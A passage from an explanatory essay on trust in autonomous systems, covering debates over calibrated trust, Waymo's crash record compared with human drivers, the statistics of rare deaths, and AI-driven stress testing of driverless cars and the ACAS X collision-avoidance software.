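### Whether trust is needed

This arithmetic does not include the pharmacist's attitude toward the robot. She could dislike it, follow a note saying "check it when wet", and lose no more than someone who had carefully adjusted her trust. Some researchers therefore prefer to study reliance directly. Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring it with statistical decision theory, which compares what people do with the best choice available given the probabilities and consequences.

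Hobbs and colleagues note that operators with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, argue that more trust cannot by itself produce appropriate reliance. It makes people more willing to follow a system's advice, which helps when the advice is right, but it doesn't help them recognise bad advice. They suggest treating distrust as a separate attitude that can exist alongside trust. On this view, the pharmacist who uses her robot every day and watches it closely in the rain has a lot of both trust and distrust. They concede that there is little evidence for separating the two, and that much of the work on the idea restates common sense.

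Lee and See reply that people seldom calculate. Emotion and habit guide them when no rule applies or they have no time to think, and trust is part of that guidance. In studies they cite, people with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion could reason normally but did badly in a gambling task, because they kept choosing options with poor long-term results. Healthy players began to avoid the risky choices before they could say which ones were risky. Gambling tasks do not test trust in machines, so this support is indirect. It still seems right that the note above the till works only for hazards that someone has foreseen. A company that runs a thousand robots could set its policy from failure rates alone, but a customer who finds one stuck across her doorstep does not have those rates and will act on whatever trust she has.

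Another criticism is that what people say about their trust is a poor guide to what they do. Baltes and colleagues point out that many software developers use AI coding assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. In work that Lee and See cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet were more likely to disregard the automated ones. Inferring trust from behaviour is just as unsafe, because a developer with a deadline may accept code that he doubts. Baltes and colleagues criticise studies that treat a developer's acceptance of suggested code as a measure of trust, some of which have co-authors from companies that want more people to adopt these tools.

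Lee and See can accept such results, because they never claimed that trust alone determines reliance. They could also point to an experiment in which an equation for how trust changes over time accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in operators' reliance on automation. Jacovi and colleagues offer another explanation for weak results: many researchers ask about trust where nothing is at stake. They examined seven sets of language tasks that researchers use to study AI explanations, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and risk for a question about trust to be meaningful. This could explain weak results in some surveys, but not those for coding assistants, which developers use on real work.

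### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

Michaela Benk, who co-wrote the 2023 review of research on trust in AI, later questioned the aim itself. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true, and the hiker takes it. But the path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust was accurate but did not make the decision a good one.

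Benk and Sokol explain this with a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, people can list every possible state of affairs and its consequences, and they know or can find out the probabilities. In a large-world problem, they cannot complete the list and may not even be sure what they want. Calibrating trust assumes that someone can tell whether the AI's answer was correct, that the standard for judging it does not change, and that the goals and options are settled in advance. In a large world, all three assumptions can fail. For instance, an AI adviser might change what its user wants, and therefore the standard she would use to judge its advice.

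Benk and Sokol also argue that trusting an AI is only one way to handle uncertainty. People can delegate by accepting its recommendation, but they can also adopt a rule, follow a routine or proceed in small steps. The hiker could have turned back, waited for the fog to lift or called someone with more experience. A study that recorded only whether the hiker took the tool's advice would miss these options. Benk and Sokol want researchers to examine how people and AI systems work out together what the problem is and which strategy suits it, before anyone asks whether to accept a particular answer.

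They raise the same objection to Guo and colleagues' method, which they say works only once someone has settled the decision problem. Replacing trust with calibrated reliance would therefore not answer their objection.

Jacovi and colleagues have a partial answer, because the hiker's tool fulfilled its contract, which was to find the shorter path. The mistake was to assume that a tool trusted for distances could also be trusted about storms, and stating the contract is meant to prevent that. Benk and Sokol could reply that in a large world nobody can write the whole contract beforehand. The hiker, for example, did not know that shelter would matter. They do not claim that trust is irrelevant, and they accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. They also admit that their alternative is hard to apply, because most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision successful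 after a head injury, however sound the reasoning.

The critique is strongest against open-ended advice, such as a software agent's suggestions about whether to change careers. Most of the pharmacist's problem is narrower, because she can count how often the robot delivers the package undamaged. But even a narrow task can contain situations that the designers left out. Uber left jaywalkers off its list, and could have added them by asking its own test operators.

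## The view that the real-world record should decide

Some advocates of driverless cars would set aside questions about trust and count injuries instead. They argue that cities should welcome the cars if they hurt fewer people than human drivers do on the same roads, even if they sometimes fail in ways that look stupid. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026) makes this case in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, using a power cut in San Francisco as his example. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire blacked out roughly 130,000 homes and businesses. Waymo had programmed its taxis to treat dead traffic signals as four-way stops and sometimes to ask a remote worker for confirmation. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, so some cars stopped at dark junctions with hazard lights blinking. A city supervisor called for a hearing. But no Waymo crashed,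 and the company later reported that its cars had driven through more than 7,000 dark junctions. Slotkin writes that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving cars driven by people, and that those deaths did not make the news.

Slotkin is comparing a whole country with one company's fleet. Americans drive more than 8 billion miles a day, while Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than the average driver, they would usually go months without a death, so one night without injuries is weak evidence that they are safer. The company's cumulative record is much better evidence, and Slotkin relies on it for his main claim, that holding machines to perfection delays a technology that would save lives. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, agreed in the association's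 *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), writing that the standard should be "progress, not perfection" and that people should judge the cars by data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video.

### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, modelled this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing cars that are only slightly safer than people with waiting years for much safer ones. According to the summary on Waymo's safety page, releasing the cars earlier prevented more harm.

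Releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people could save lives, but not if early crashes delay much safer cars for too long. Suppose 1,000 people a year die on trips that driverless cars could take over. Cars that are 10 percent safer than people would save 100 lives a year, so releasing them now, instead of waiting ten years for cars that are 80 percent safer, would save 1,000 lives if the better cars still arrived on time. If early crashes led regulators to delay the better cars by two years, 700 more people would die in each year of delay, because the better cars would have saved 800 lives a year instead of 100. Those 1,400 deaths would exceed the 1,000 lives saved by starting early.

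Such setbacks do happen. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out in *Rise of the machines* that two notorious crashes were enough to shut down driverless programmes. One was Uber's crash in Tempe. In the other, in 2023, a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The argument against waiting is therefore strongest for cars that already have a good record.

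### How IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers

*Rise of the machines* is the full study behind the IIHS figures. Its three researchers started with the crash reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires from companies that run automated vehicles. There were 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, but many were duplicates, partly because General Motors had to file its own report of every Cruise crash. Removing these left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, that happened while a person was driving, or that they did not consider crashes, such as a parking gate arm striking a car. Two more had accounts too incomplete to use, which left 736.

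Three reviewers read the written accounts to decide which of these crashes a person would have reported to the police, imagining each car without its expensive sensors and company name. They counted every crash in which an airbag went off. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, they judged a police report unlikely. A case was decided if at least two of the three agreed, and they settled the rest by discussion. They classed 80 crashes as reportable and 79 as possibly reportable, and counted both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, which were driverless in 64.

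The human crash rate comes from police-reported crashes in state databases in Arizona, California and Texas, and mileage from federal statistics. It excludes freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet run. Each vehicle in a crash counted once, so a collision between two human drivers added two to the human total. Human drivers had about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo had 64 in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68 percent lower. At the human rate, it would have had about 203.

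The researchers excluded 308 of the 372 crashes reported for driverless Waymos. If they had kept them all, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, but they would have been comparing scrapes with crashes reported to the police. The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308, or almost half.

The researchers also checked their judgements against mentions of police in the company reports. Police were involved in 68 percent of the crashes they called reportable, 42 percent of the possible ones and 16 percent of those they excluded. They concluded that they had probably overcounted the machines' crashes. The percentages do not clearly support this, because they imply that police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 counted. But police can attend a crash without filing a report, so the count was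 not necessarily too low. Even if Waymo's count were too low in that proportion, its rate would still be about 64 percent below the human one.

Chance adds some uncertainty too, since Waymo would probably not have exactly 64 crashes again if it drove another 50 million miles with the same software on the same roads. Statisticians usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 49 to 82 crashes, or 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. Even the top of that range is well below 4.06.

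The ranges for single cities are wider, because each had fewer crashes.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

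Austin's figure is almost useless because the crash counts are so small. Waymo had two crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 in that distance, so Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times as high. In San Francisco, the plausible range is about 4 to 58 percent below the human rate. The Phoenix comparison is also affected by reporting rules. Arizona's threshold for reporting damage was $300, against $1,000 in California and Texas, so minor human crashes were more likely to enter its database.

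Waymo also had 14 injury crashes, 81 percent fewer per mile. The injuries in another seven crashes were of unknown severity. Adding all seven to Waymo's count and none to the human one still leaves a reduction of about 72 percent. Some of that reduction comes from empty cars, since 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo points out that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

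The kinds of crash also differed. Waymos rear-ended another vehicle 91 percent less often per mile than human drivers did, although this is based on only two crashes. They were the striking vehicle in 11 of the 64 crashes. Three crashes involved cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but too few to show a difference.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo has since published figures for a much longer distance, 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities up to June 2026. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Nine crashes injured cyclists, 86 percent fewer than the expected 65, which partly resolves the doubt left by the three in the IIHS study.

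In a post on 24 September 2026, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injury. It calculated this number by subtracting its actual injury crashes from the number expected of human drivers and assuming at least one injured person in each crash. The claim's accuracy therefore depends on the estimate for human drivers.

That estimate depends heavily on method. Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 in their IIHS study. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes, but adding those back would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same adjustment makes the two sources almost agree. The remaining gap in San Francisco probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo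 gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Waymo's approach is reasonable for a city taxi service because crashes are more frequent in dense districts, but it seems to more than triple the human rate. Waymo's cars do better than human drivers in San Francisco by either method, with 90 percent fewer injury crashes by Waymo's and 76 percent fewer by IIHS's.

### Why deaths are harder to count

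Nobody died in the driverless Waymo crashes that IIHS studied, but this does not show that the cars are less deadly than human drivers. If deaths occur at a steady rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. So n miles without a death show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/n.

Kalra and her RAND colleague Susan Paddock applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take a hundred test cars, driving day and night, about 12.5 years.

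For the 50 million miles in the IIHS study, 3/n is 6 deaths per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles, a figure that counts every vehicle involved and leaves out freeways. Waymo's clean record is therefore consistent with cars almost three times as deadly as human drivers. Cars as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same record.

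Waymo's latest total of 271.3 million miles is very close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, which applies only to a fleet with no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. Its category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, and the published percentages imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. This is strong evidence of fewer serious injuries, but it leaves the death rate uncertain.

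Even deciding which deaths to count can be difficult. *Man dies after being hit by car* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's safety figures include crashes regardless of fault, so a death like this would count against Waymo if it happened in a city the figures covered, but someone who wanted to know whether Waymo's software kills people would leave it out.

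If a fleet were 20 percent less deadly than human drivers, it would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of proving it, and about 43 people would die over that distance. Adkins's "millions of miles" are enough to judge crashes and most injuries, but not deaths. Advocates of AI testing propose looking for rare failures in simulators instead of waiting for them on the road.

### Which drivers to compare with

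Human crash rates include crashes by drivers who are drunk, texting or racing. Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, reports that many safety experts want a higher standard, such as professional drivers or at least drivers on good behaviour. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets such a standard, aiming for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than people does not make a driverless fleet safe.

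Waymo replies that comparing its cars with all drivers shows the effect they have on real roads. It would also like to compare them with sober, attentive drivers (and does so in its own testing before release), but nobody records how many miles such people drive. If drunk or distracted people drove one mile in 20 and crashed ten times as often per mile as everyone else, everyone else's rate would be 2.8 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for all drivers. Waymo's rate of 1.28 would still be 54 percent lower. To match Waymo, careful drivers would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver. Some may, but they can't avoid every crash that other people cause. The choice of standard probably matters more for deaths, because drunk and reckless drivers likely cause a larger share of them.

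A crash rate also cannot show whether a car drove carefully enough in a particular case. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* describes a crash near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and a driverless Waymo hit the child, causing minor injuries. The crash counts as one minor injury in the statistics, however carefully the car was driving. NHTSA opened an investigation into, among other things, whether the car had shown the caution expected near a school. A careful driver might have slowed down on seeing the SUV and the other children. Comparing the car with an average driver makes sense when deciding whether a city gains by allowing the taxis, but the child's parents could fairly expect the car to drive as well as a careful driver.

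Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues that Waymos should be compared with public transport, which is far safer than any car. It also cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15 percent more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Extra miles lead to extra crashes, even at a low crash rate. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent to cancel out its safety benefit. By Waymo's own figures, the miles would have to grow even more, over fivefold, for trips that would otherwise have had a human driver. But there may be no safety benefit if its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

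### Missing miles and changing software

The IIHS comparison covers only Waymo. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that met the criteria for inclusion, but the researchers could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise never published the mileage they needed. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their rollout in Austin, but gives no mileage to support this. A good record for Waymo is not evidence about either company, and companies with poor records have more reason to withhold their mileage.

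Waymo also reports its own mileage, and every company reports its own crashes. In 2024, NHTSA announced a settlement with Cruise, which had failed to fully report that its car dragged the pedestrian. Many advocates of the real-world record accept that it needs better data. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, Slotkin wants independent checks and more comprehensive reporting of crashes and miles driven. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month and place, with separate totals for driverless and supervised driving. They add that reading crash accounts by hand will not be feasible as fleets grow.

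Another objection is that developers keep changing the software, so a record combines results from many past versions. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool data in this way, even combining data on automatic braking systems from different manufacturers, and that recent miles make up most of its total because the fleet has grown. It also says that it assesses every new version before release. The IIHS figures show no sign that safety worsened up to 2024, as the crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024.

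Still, the pooled record would be slow to reveal a bad update. Suppose the fleet drives 4 million miles in the first week after an update. At the rate IIHS found, it would have about five reportable crashes and one injury crash. If the update had doubled the risk of injury, the company would expect two injury crashes instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only a very large or very frequent fault would stand out so soon.

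Waymo is also expanding into new operating conditions. In August 2026, it opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston and was preparing to take passengers on freeways in Dallas. Its safety figures cover five other cities, which get almost no snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in places Waymo has yet to enter.

### Failures that are not crashes

Driverless cars can be dangerous without hitting anything. Engadget reports that Waymo issued a recall in 2026 after several of its taxis drove into flooded streets. In July, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles that could fail to recognise smoke, after one drove into an active emergency. Waymos have also passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency crews. Domonoske watched one block a junction in Los Angeles for about four minutes while construction workers tried to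 get a truck through.

Advocates can reply that crash statistics already include some of this harm. Waymo says its figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its cars that has stopped in the road. The figures still leave out a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind that car. People block ambulances and drive into floodwater too, but nobody has counted how often they do so per mile, so no one can say whether autonomous cars are worse. Advocates could also point to the recalls as evidence that companies correct faults. When Waymo fixes its software, it can fix every car, whereas when one driver learns not to enter floodwater, other drivers don't learn it too.

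The same uniformity makes some failures worse. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road. A hundred human drivers would rarely make the same mistake at the same moment. An average rate per mile is the same whether a hundred cars stall in one city on one evening or at different times over a year, but a hundred stalls at once could leave a fire engine with no way through.

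Driverless crash rates also leave out injuries to the people who test the cars. According to Engadget, the news site TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that test drivers at Waymo and Zoox had suffered dozens of injuries the year before. They had sprains and whiplash, most often from sudden braking, sometimes for debris that did not exist. The workplace safety data behind the report were incomplete, because US rules require companies to report only some injuries. Waymo's comparison with human drivers would not include these injuries, because it covers only miles without a human driver and a hard stop that hits nothing is not a crash. Dozens of sprains would not outweigh Waymo's 841 fewer injury crashes, but they are still a harm to employees from developing the cars.

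### Robots without a record

To judge any other robot this way, researchers would need to know how many times it failed, how much it worked, and how often people fail at the same job in the same conditions. These figures exist for cars largely because governments already tracked human driving. No comparable system covers delivery robots on pavements or robots in people's homes, and the people they replace seldom record their own failures. A household robot's maker could count the plates it breaks, but would have little to compare that count with, because few families know how many they break.

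A good count may also take a long time. In the care home described earlier, nurses drop one patient in every 50,000 lifts. By the 3/n rule, the robot would need 150,000 lifts without a drop to show that it was no worse. At 100 lifts a day, that would take about four years, and even a robot that dropped patients a quarter as often as the nurses would have slightly less than an even chance of completing them all without a drop. Many homes could reach the total sooner by pooling their records, provided that they used the same robot with the same software and all reported their drops.

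For software agents, it is also hard to decide what to count. One mile of driving in Phoenix is roughly comparable to another, but an agent's tasks can be as different as booking a flight and deleting a database. An agent might complete thousands of bookings without showing anything about how it would handle the database. Its developer may also replace the underlying model before anyone has recorded enough failures to calculate a failure rate.

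## The view that AI should test autonomous systems

Advocates of AI testing want AI programs to stage dangerous situations in simulators or on closed tracks, because such situations are rare on the road. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts the crash rate of average American drivers at about 1.9 per million miles. A test car as safe as those drivers would therefore drive about 500,000 miles between crashes in ordinary traffic, and deaths are much rarer. A simulator that only imitated ordinary traffic would have the same problem, because nearly all the driving in it would be uneventful.

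Shuo Feng, an engineer at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the first author of that study, described the alternative as "essentially AI against AI" in the university's *Accelerated crash tests for autonomous vehicles*. One AI program drives the car under test, and another controls the surrounding traffic to expose the car's weaknesses. Feng thinks the same method could test drones and humanlike robots.

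Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford engineer who works on aircraft and driverless cars, makes a more cautious case in Stanford University's *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments*. He says that engineers often run huge numbers of simulations before finding a single failure, which is costly, and that AI can guide the search. But he adds that engineers could always run more simulations and have no hard guarantee that they have caught everything. He thinks a company should follow its simulations with a small deployment, learn from it and expand gradually, as Waymo did in San Francisco. AI testing would then come before the real-world record without replacing it.

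Kochenderfer's colleague Anthony Corso compares AI testing to a video game played in reverse, in which the player wins by making the car crash. In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), he separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failures, and estimating how probable failures are. The first is too easy for a city car, because some freak situation will always make it crash. Yet of the nine available tools that Corso and his colleagues surveyed, seven did only that, one looked for the most likely failures, and one estimated probabilities. Corso did not think any of them could justify formal approval of a vehicle.

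### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely failure. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and gradually chooses high-scoring actions more often. Ritchie Lee of NASA and his co-authors describe the method in detail in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018).

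In an ordinary simulation, a random number generator determines whether the wind gusts, a sensor misjudges a distance or a pedestrian speeds up. Lee and colleagues call these random influences disturbances. In adaptive stress testing, an AI tester chooses them instead. After it picks a disturbance, the simulator moves forward by a fraction of a second or so, and the system under test responds. The simulator then outputs how likely the disturbance was and whether the system has failed. This repeats until the system fails or time runs out, and then the tester starts a new run. Over thousands of runs, the tester learns which sequences of disturbances are relatively likely and lead to failure. It doesn't need access to the system's inner workings, so it can test software that a company keeps secret.

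The aim is to find the sequence of disturbances x₁, x₂, … xₙ with the highest probability

p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ),

among all the sequences that end in failure. At each step, the tester's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the best total score is also the most probable one. A collision ends the run with a large reward. A miss ends it with a penalty that grows with the distance by which the system escaped, so a near miss scores better than a wide one. This partial credit gives the tester something to learn from before it has caused any collisions.

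Suppose a simulated pedestrian can reach a collision by two paths of three moves each. The moves on the first path have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.1. Those on the second have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, which multiply to about 0.008. The tester should settle on the first path, which is about 12 times as likely, even though two moves on the second path are more likely than any on the first. Without this preference for likely moves, it would keep returning to crashes that no driver could avoid. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment.

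Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure sets an upper limit on the probability of any other failure. But this limit applies to each path separately, not to the total risk. If the most likely path to a crash had a probability of one in a billion, and ten million other paths each had half that probability, the car would still crash in about one run in 200. The limit also fails if the search settles on a path that is only more likely than similar paths, which the researchers admit can happen. They say the method is no "silver bullet", partly because it needs accurate models of everyone in the scene.

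### A pedestrian crossing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) tried the method on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. The car followed a simple formula that treated the nearest pedestrian on the road as a vehicle to keep behind, which made the car stop at the crossing. The formula ignored anyone still on the kerb.

The tester controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. The researchers assumed that people mostly walk in a straight line, so the tester lost points for sharp turns and sudden sprints. It also lost 10,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end. It therefore lost 10,500 points for missing by half a metre and 15,000 for missing by five metres.

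The tester found collisions in all three situations. When one pedestrian started close to the road, it made the pedestrian turn toward the car, and when two pedestrians crossed from opposite sides, it steered one of them into the car. The researchers blamed the pedestrian both times and concluded that the car's designers had nothing to fix. But when a lone pedestrian started two metres farther back, the tester caused a collision with almost no unusual movement. The pedestrian walked into the road, and the car had very little time to respond because it had not been monitoring the pavement. The researchers suggested that it should check for people beyond the kerb.

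To find more of these useful failures, a tester would have to score only the collisions for which the car was to blame. This would require formal rules for assigning blame, which Koren and colleagues left for later work. They also deliberately chose an unsafe driving formula to show that the tester could expose its fault. The study shows that the method works on a system with an obvious fault, but not how well it would work on software whose developers have already removed such faults.

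The researchers also compared two ways of running the search. Monte Carlo tree search builds a branching record of the moves it has tried and explores the promising branches further, while deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the moves. They reported that the neural network found collisions that were more likely to occur, using less than 1 percent as many simulator steps as the tree search. Their figures support this for two of the situations, but in the third, where the pedestrian started farther back, the network needed 43 percent as many steps. The tree search's step totals also cover 100 runs, so its disadvantage in a single run was much smaller.

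### Aircraft on collision courses

A harder test was ACAS X, software that watches for nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their altitude. Kochenderfer, whose early work led to its creation, was one of the researchers who stress-tested it with Lee. They tested prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration before RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in 2018 as the successor to an older system called TCAS. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The tester chose how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The pilots obeyed every instruction, but took five seconds to respond to the first and three seconds for later ones.

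The tester started from 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near collisions in 18 of them. Random sampling found none in the same computing time. In one near collision, the software told the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb. The two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the pilot climbed from below, back toward the other aircraft.

With three aircraft, the tester found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of them, all three aircraft received the same instruction and so gained no vertical distance from each other, because the software coordinated aircraft in pairs. The developers told Lee and his colleagues that they already knew of this fault and were working on it. This is good evidence for the method, because the tester found a real fault in serious software without being directed to it.

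The 18 and 25 percent figures measure how often a determined opponent could steer an encounter into danger, and are not failure rates. Other researchers simulated almost 6 million encounters in which the pilots' behaviour was left to chance, using the same statistical model of American air traffic as the two-aircraft encounters. A later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about one encounter in 5,700. Reading the 18 percent as a failure rate would make the software seem roughly a thousand times as dangerous as that. When the tester found nothing, as in the other 82 encounters, the researchers who ran it could not tell whether the aircraft were safe or the search had missed a way to bring them together.

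The researchers judged most of the two-aircraft failures to be extremely unlikely in practice. Some were even less likely than in the simulator, because it left out the early alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic and discourage sudden manoeuvres.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the tester for finding situations in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting encounters, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. ACAS X sometimes did worse because it alerts pilots later, which spares them unnecessary alarms but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. A carmaker could use the same method to compare a software update with the previous version. Unlike a fleet's crash record, the search could find new failures before release, but it would not show how many crashes they would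 cause.

### Turning staged crashes into a failure rate

Researchers who stage dangerous events in a test have to correct for the added danger when they estimate a failure rate. The usual correction is importance sampling, which weights each result by the probability of that sequence of events in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose that another car cuts sharply in front of the car under test in one of every 10,000 encounters, and that this causes a crash 2 percent of the time. Ordinary traffic would then produce two such crashes per million encounters. The testers instead stage a cut-in during one of every ten encounters, so 10,000 encounters contain 1,000 cut-ins and 20 crashes. Because cut-ins are 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, the testers give each crash a weight of 0.001. The 20 crashes then count as 0.02 of a crash in 10,000 encounters,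 or two per million.

| | Ordinary traffic | Staged test |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Cut-ins | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Crashes | 20 | 20 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.001 |
| Crashes per million encounters | 2 | 2 |

Ordinary traffic would take 10 million encounters to produce the same 20 crashes, so staging the cut-ins makes the test 1,000 times as fast. The speedup depends on how rare the danger is in ordinary traffic. If cut-ins happened in one of every 100 encounters, staging them in one of every ten would make the test only ten times as fast.

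The correction is only as accurate as the testers' estimate of how often cut-ins happen. If the true frequency is one in 2,000, five times what they assumed, the car will crash ten times per million encounters, but the test result will still be two. Nothing in the test would reveal the mistake, because the staged cut-ins would cause about 20 crashes either way. Running more tests would only make the wrong answer look more precise. For cars, testers can estimate such frequencies from recordings of traffic. For the care home's lifting robot, they would need to know how often patients twist or grab the bed rail while being lifted, and few care homes are likely to have recorded this.

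Dangers that the testers did not think to stage cause a different error. Suppose that the car also crashes in one of every million encounters without a cut-in, perhaps because low sun blinds its camera. Its true crash rate is then three per million. A test of 10,000 encounters has only about a 1 percent chance of including one of these crashes, so its estimate will almost always be near two per million. If one did occur, the estimate would jump to about 113 per million. The crash would have a weight of about 1.1, because encounters without a cut-in are slightly less common in the test than on the road. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true rate over many repetitions of the test. But a company that ran the test once would probably conclude that its car was safer than it was.

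### Training only on dangerous moments

In real traffic, a tester has many more choices than whether to stage a cut-in. In one experiment by Feng and colleagues, the tester controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car under test. Ten times a second, each could change lanes to the left or right or choose one of 31 rates of acceleration or braking. Almost all combinations of these moves are harmless, so a neural network learns very little from most of its training, a problem engineers call sparse rewards. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) still lists it among the weaknesses of reinforcement learning for driving.

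Feng and his colleagues' solution is dense reinforcement learning. They estimate at each moment whether a crash could happen soon, for example within the next second. They discard the moments without danger, join the rest as if they were consecutive, and train the network only on those.

To see whether training only on dangerous moments helped, researchers trained two networks to cause a simulated car to crash. Each network received 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. The network that trained on every time step made no progress. The other trained on only 0.7 percent of the time steps, since about four-fifths of the runs contained no dangerous moment, and it learned to make the car crash more often.

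A tester that causes as many crashes as possible may concentrate on a few kinds of crash and neglect others, so it is not the best tool for estimating a crash rate. To estimate the rate, the researchers trained a network to make the estimate vary as little as possible from one set of tests to the next. The surrounding vehicles drove as people do in recorded traffic, except that at certain moments one of them might make a dangerous move, with a probability the network had learned. Because the researchers knew these probabilities, they could calculate how much each crash should count toward the estimate.

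They first tried the method on a simulated two-lane highway, with each test covering 400 metres. Estimating the crash rate to their chosen precision took 190 million tests with ordinary simulated traffic and an average of 91,000 with the AI tester, about 2,100 times fewer. Without retraining, the AI tester also sped up the testing of a second driving model about 1,000 times.

The car crashed about 20,000 times as often with the AI tester as in ordinary simulated traffic, but testing was only 2,100 times as fast. Unlike in the cut-in example, the crashes in Feng's tests had different weights, and a few heavily weighted ones could shift the estimate a lot. The researchers therefore needed more crashes to reach the same precision. By the study's figures, it took about 290 staged crashes to match 30 ordinary ones.

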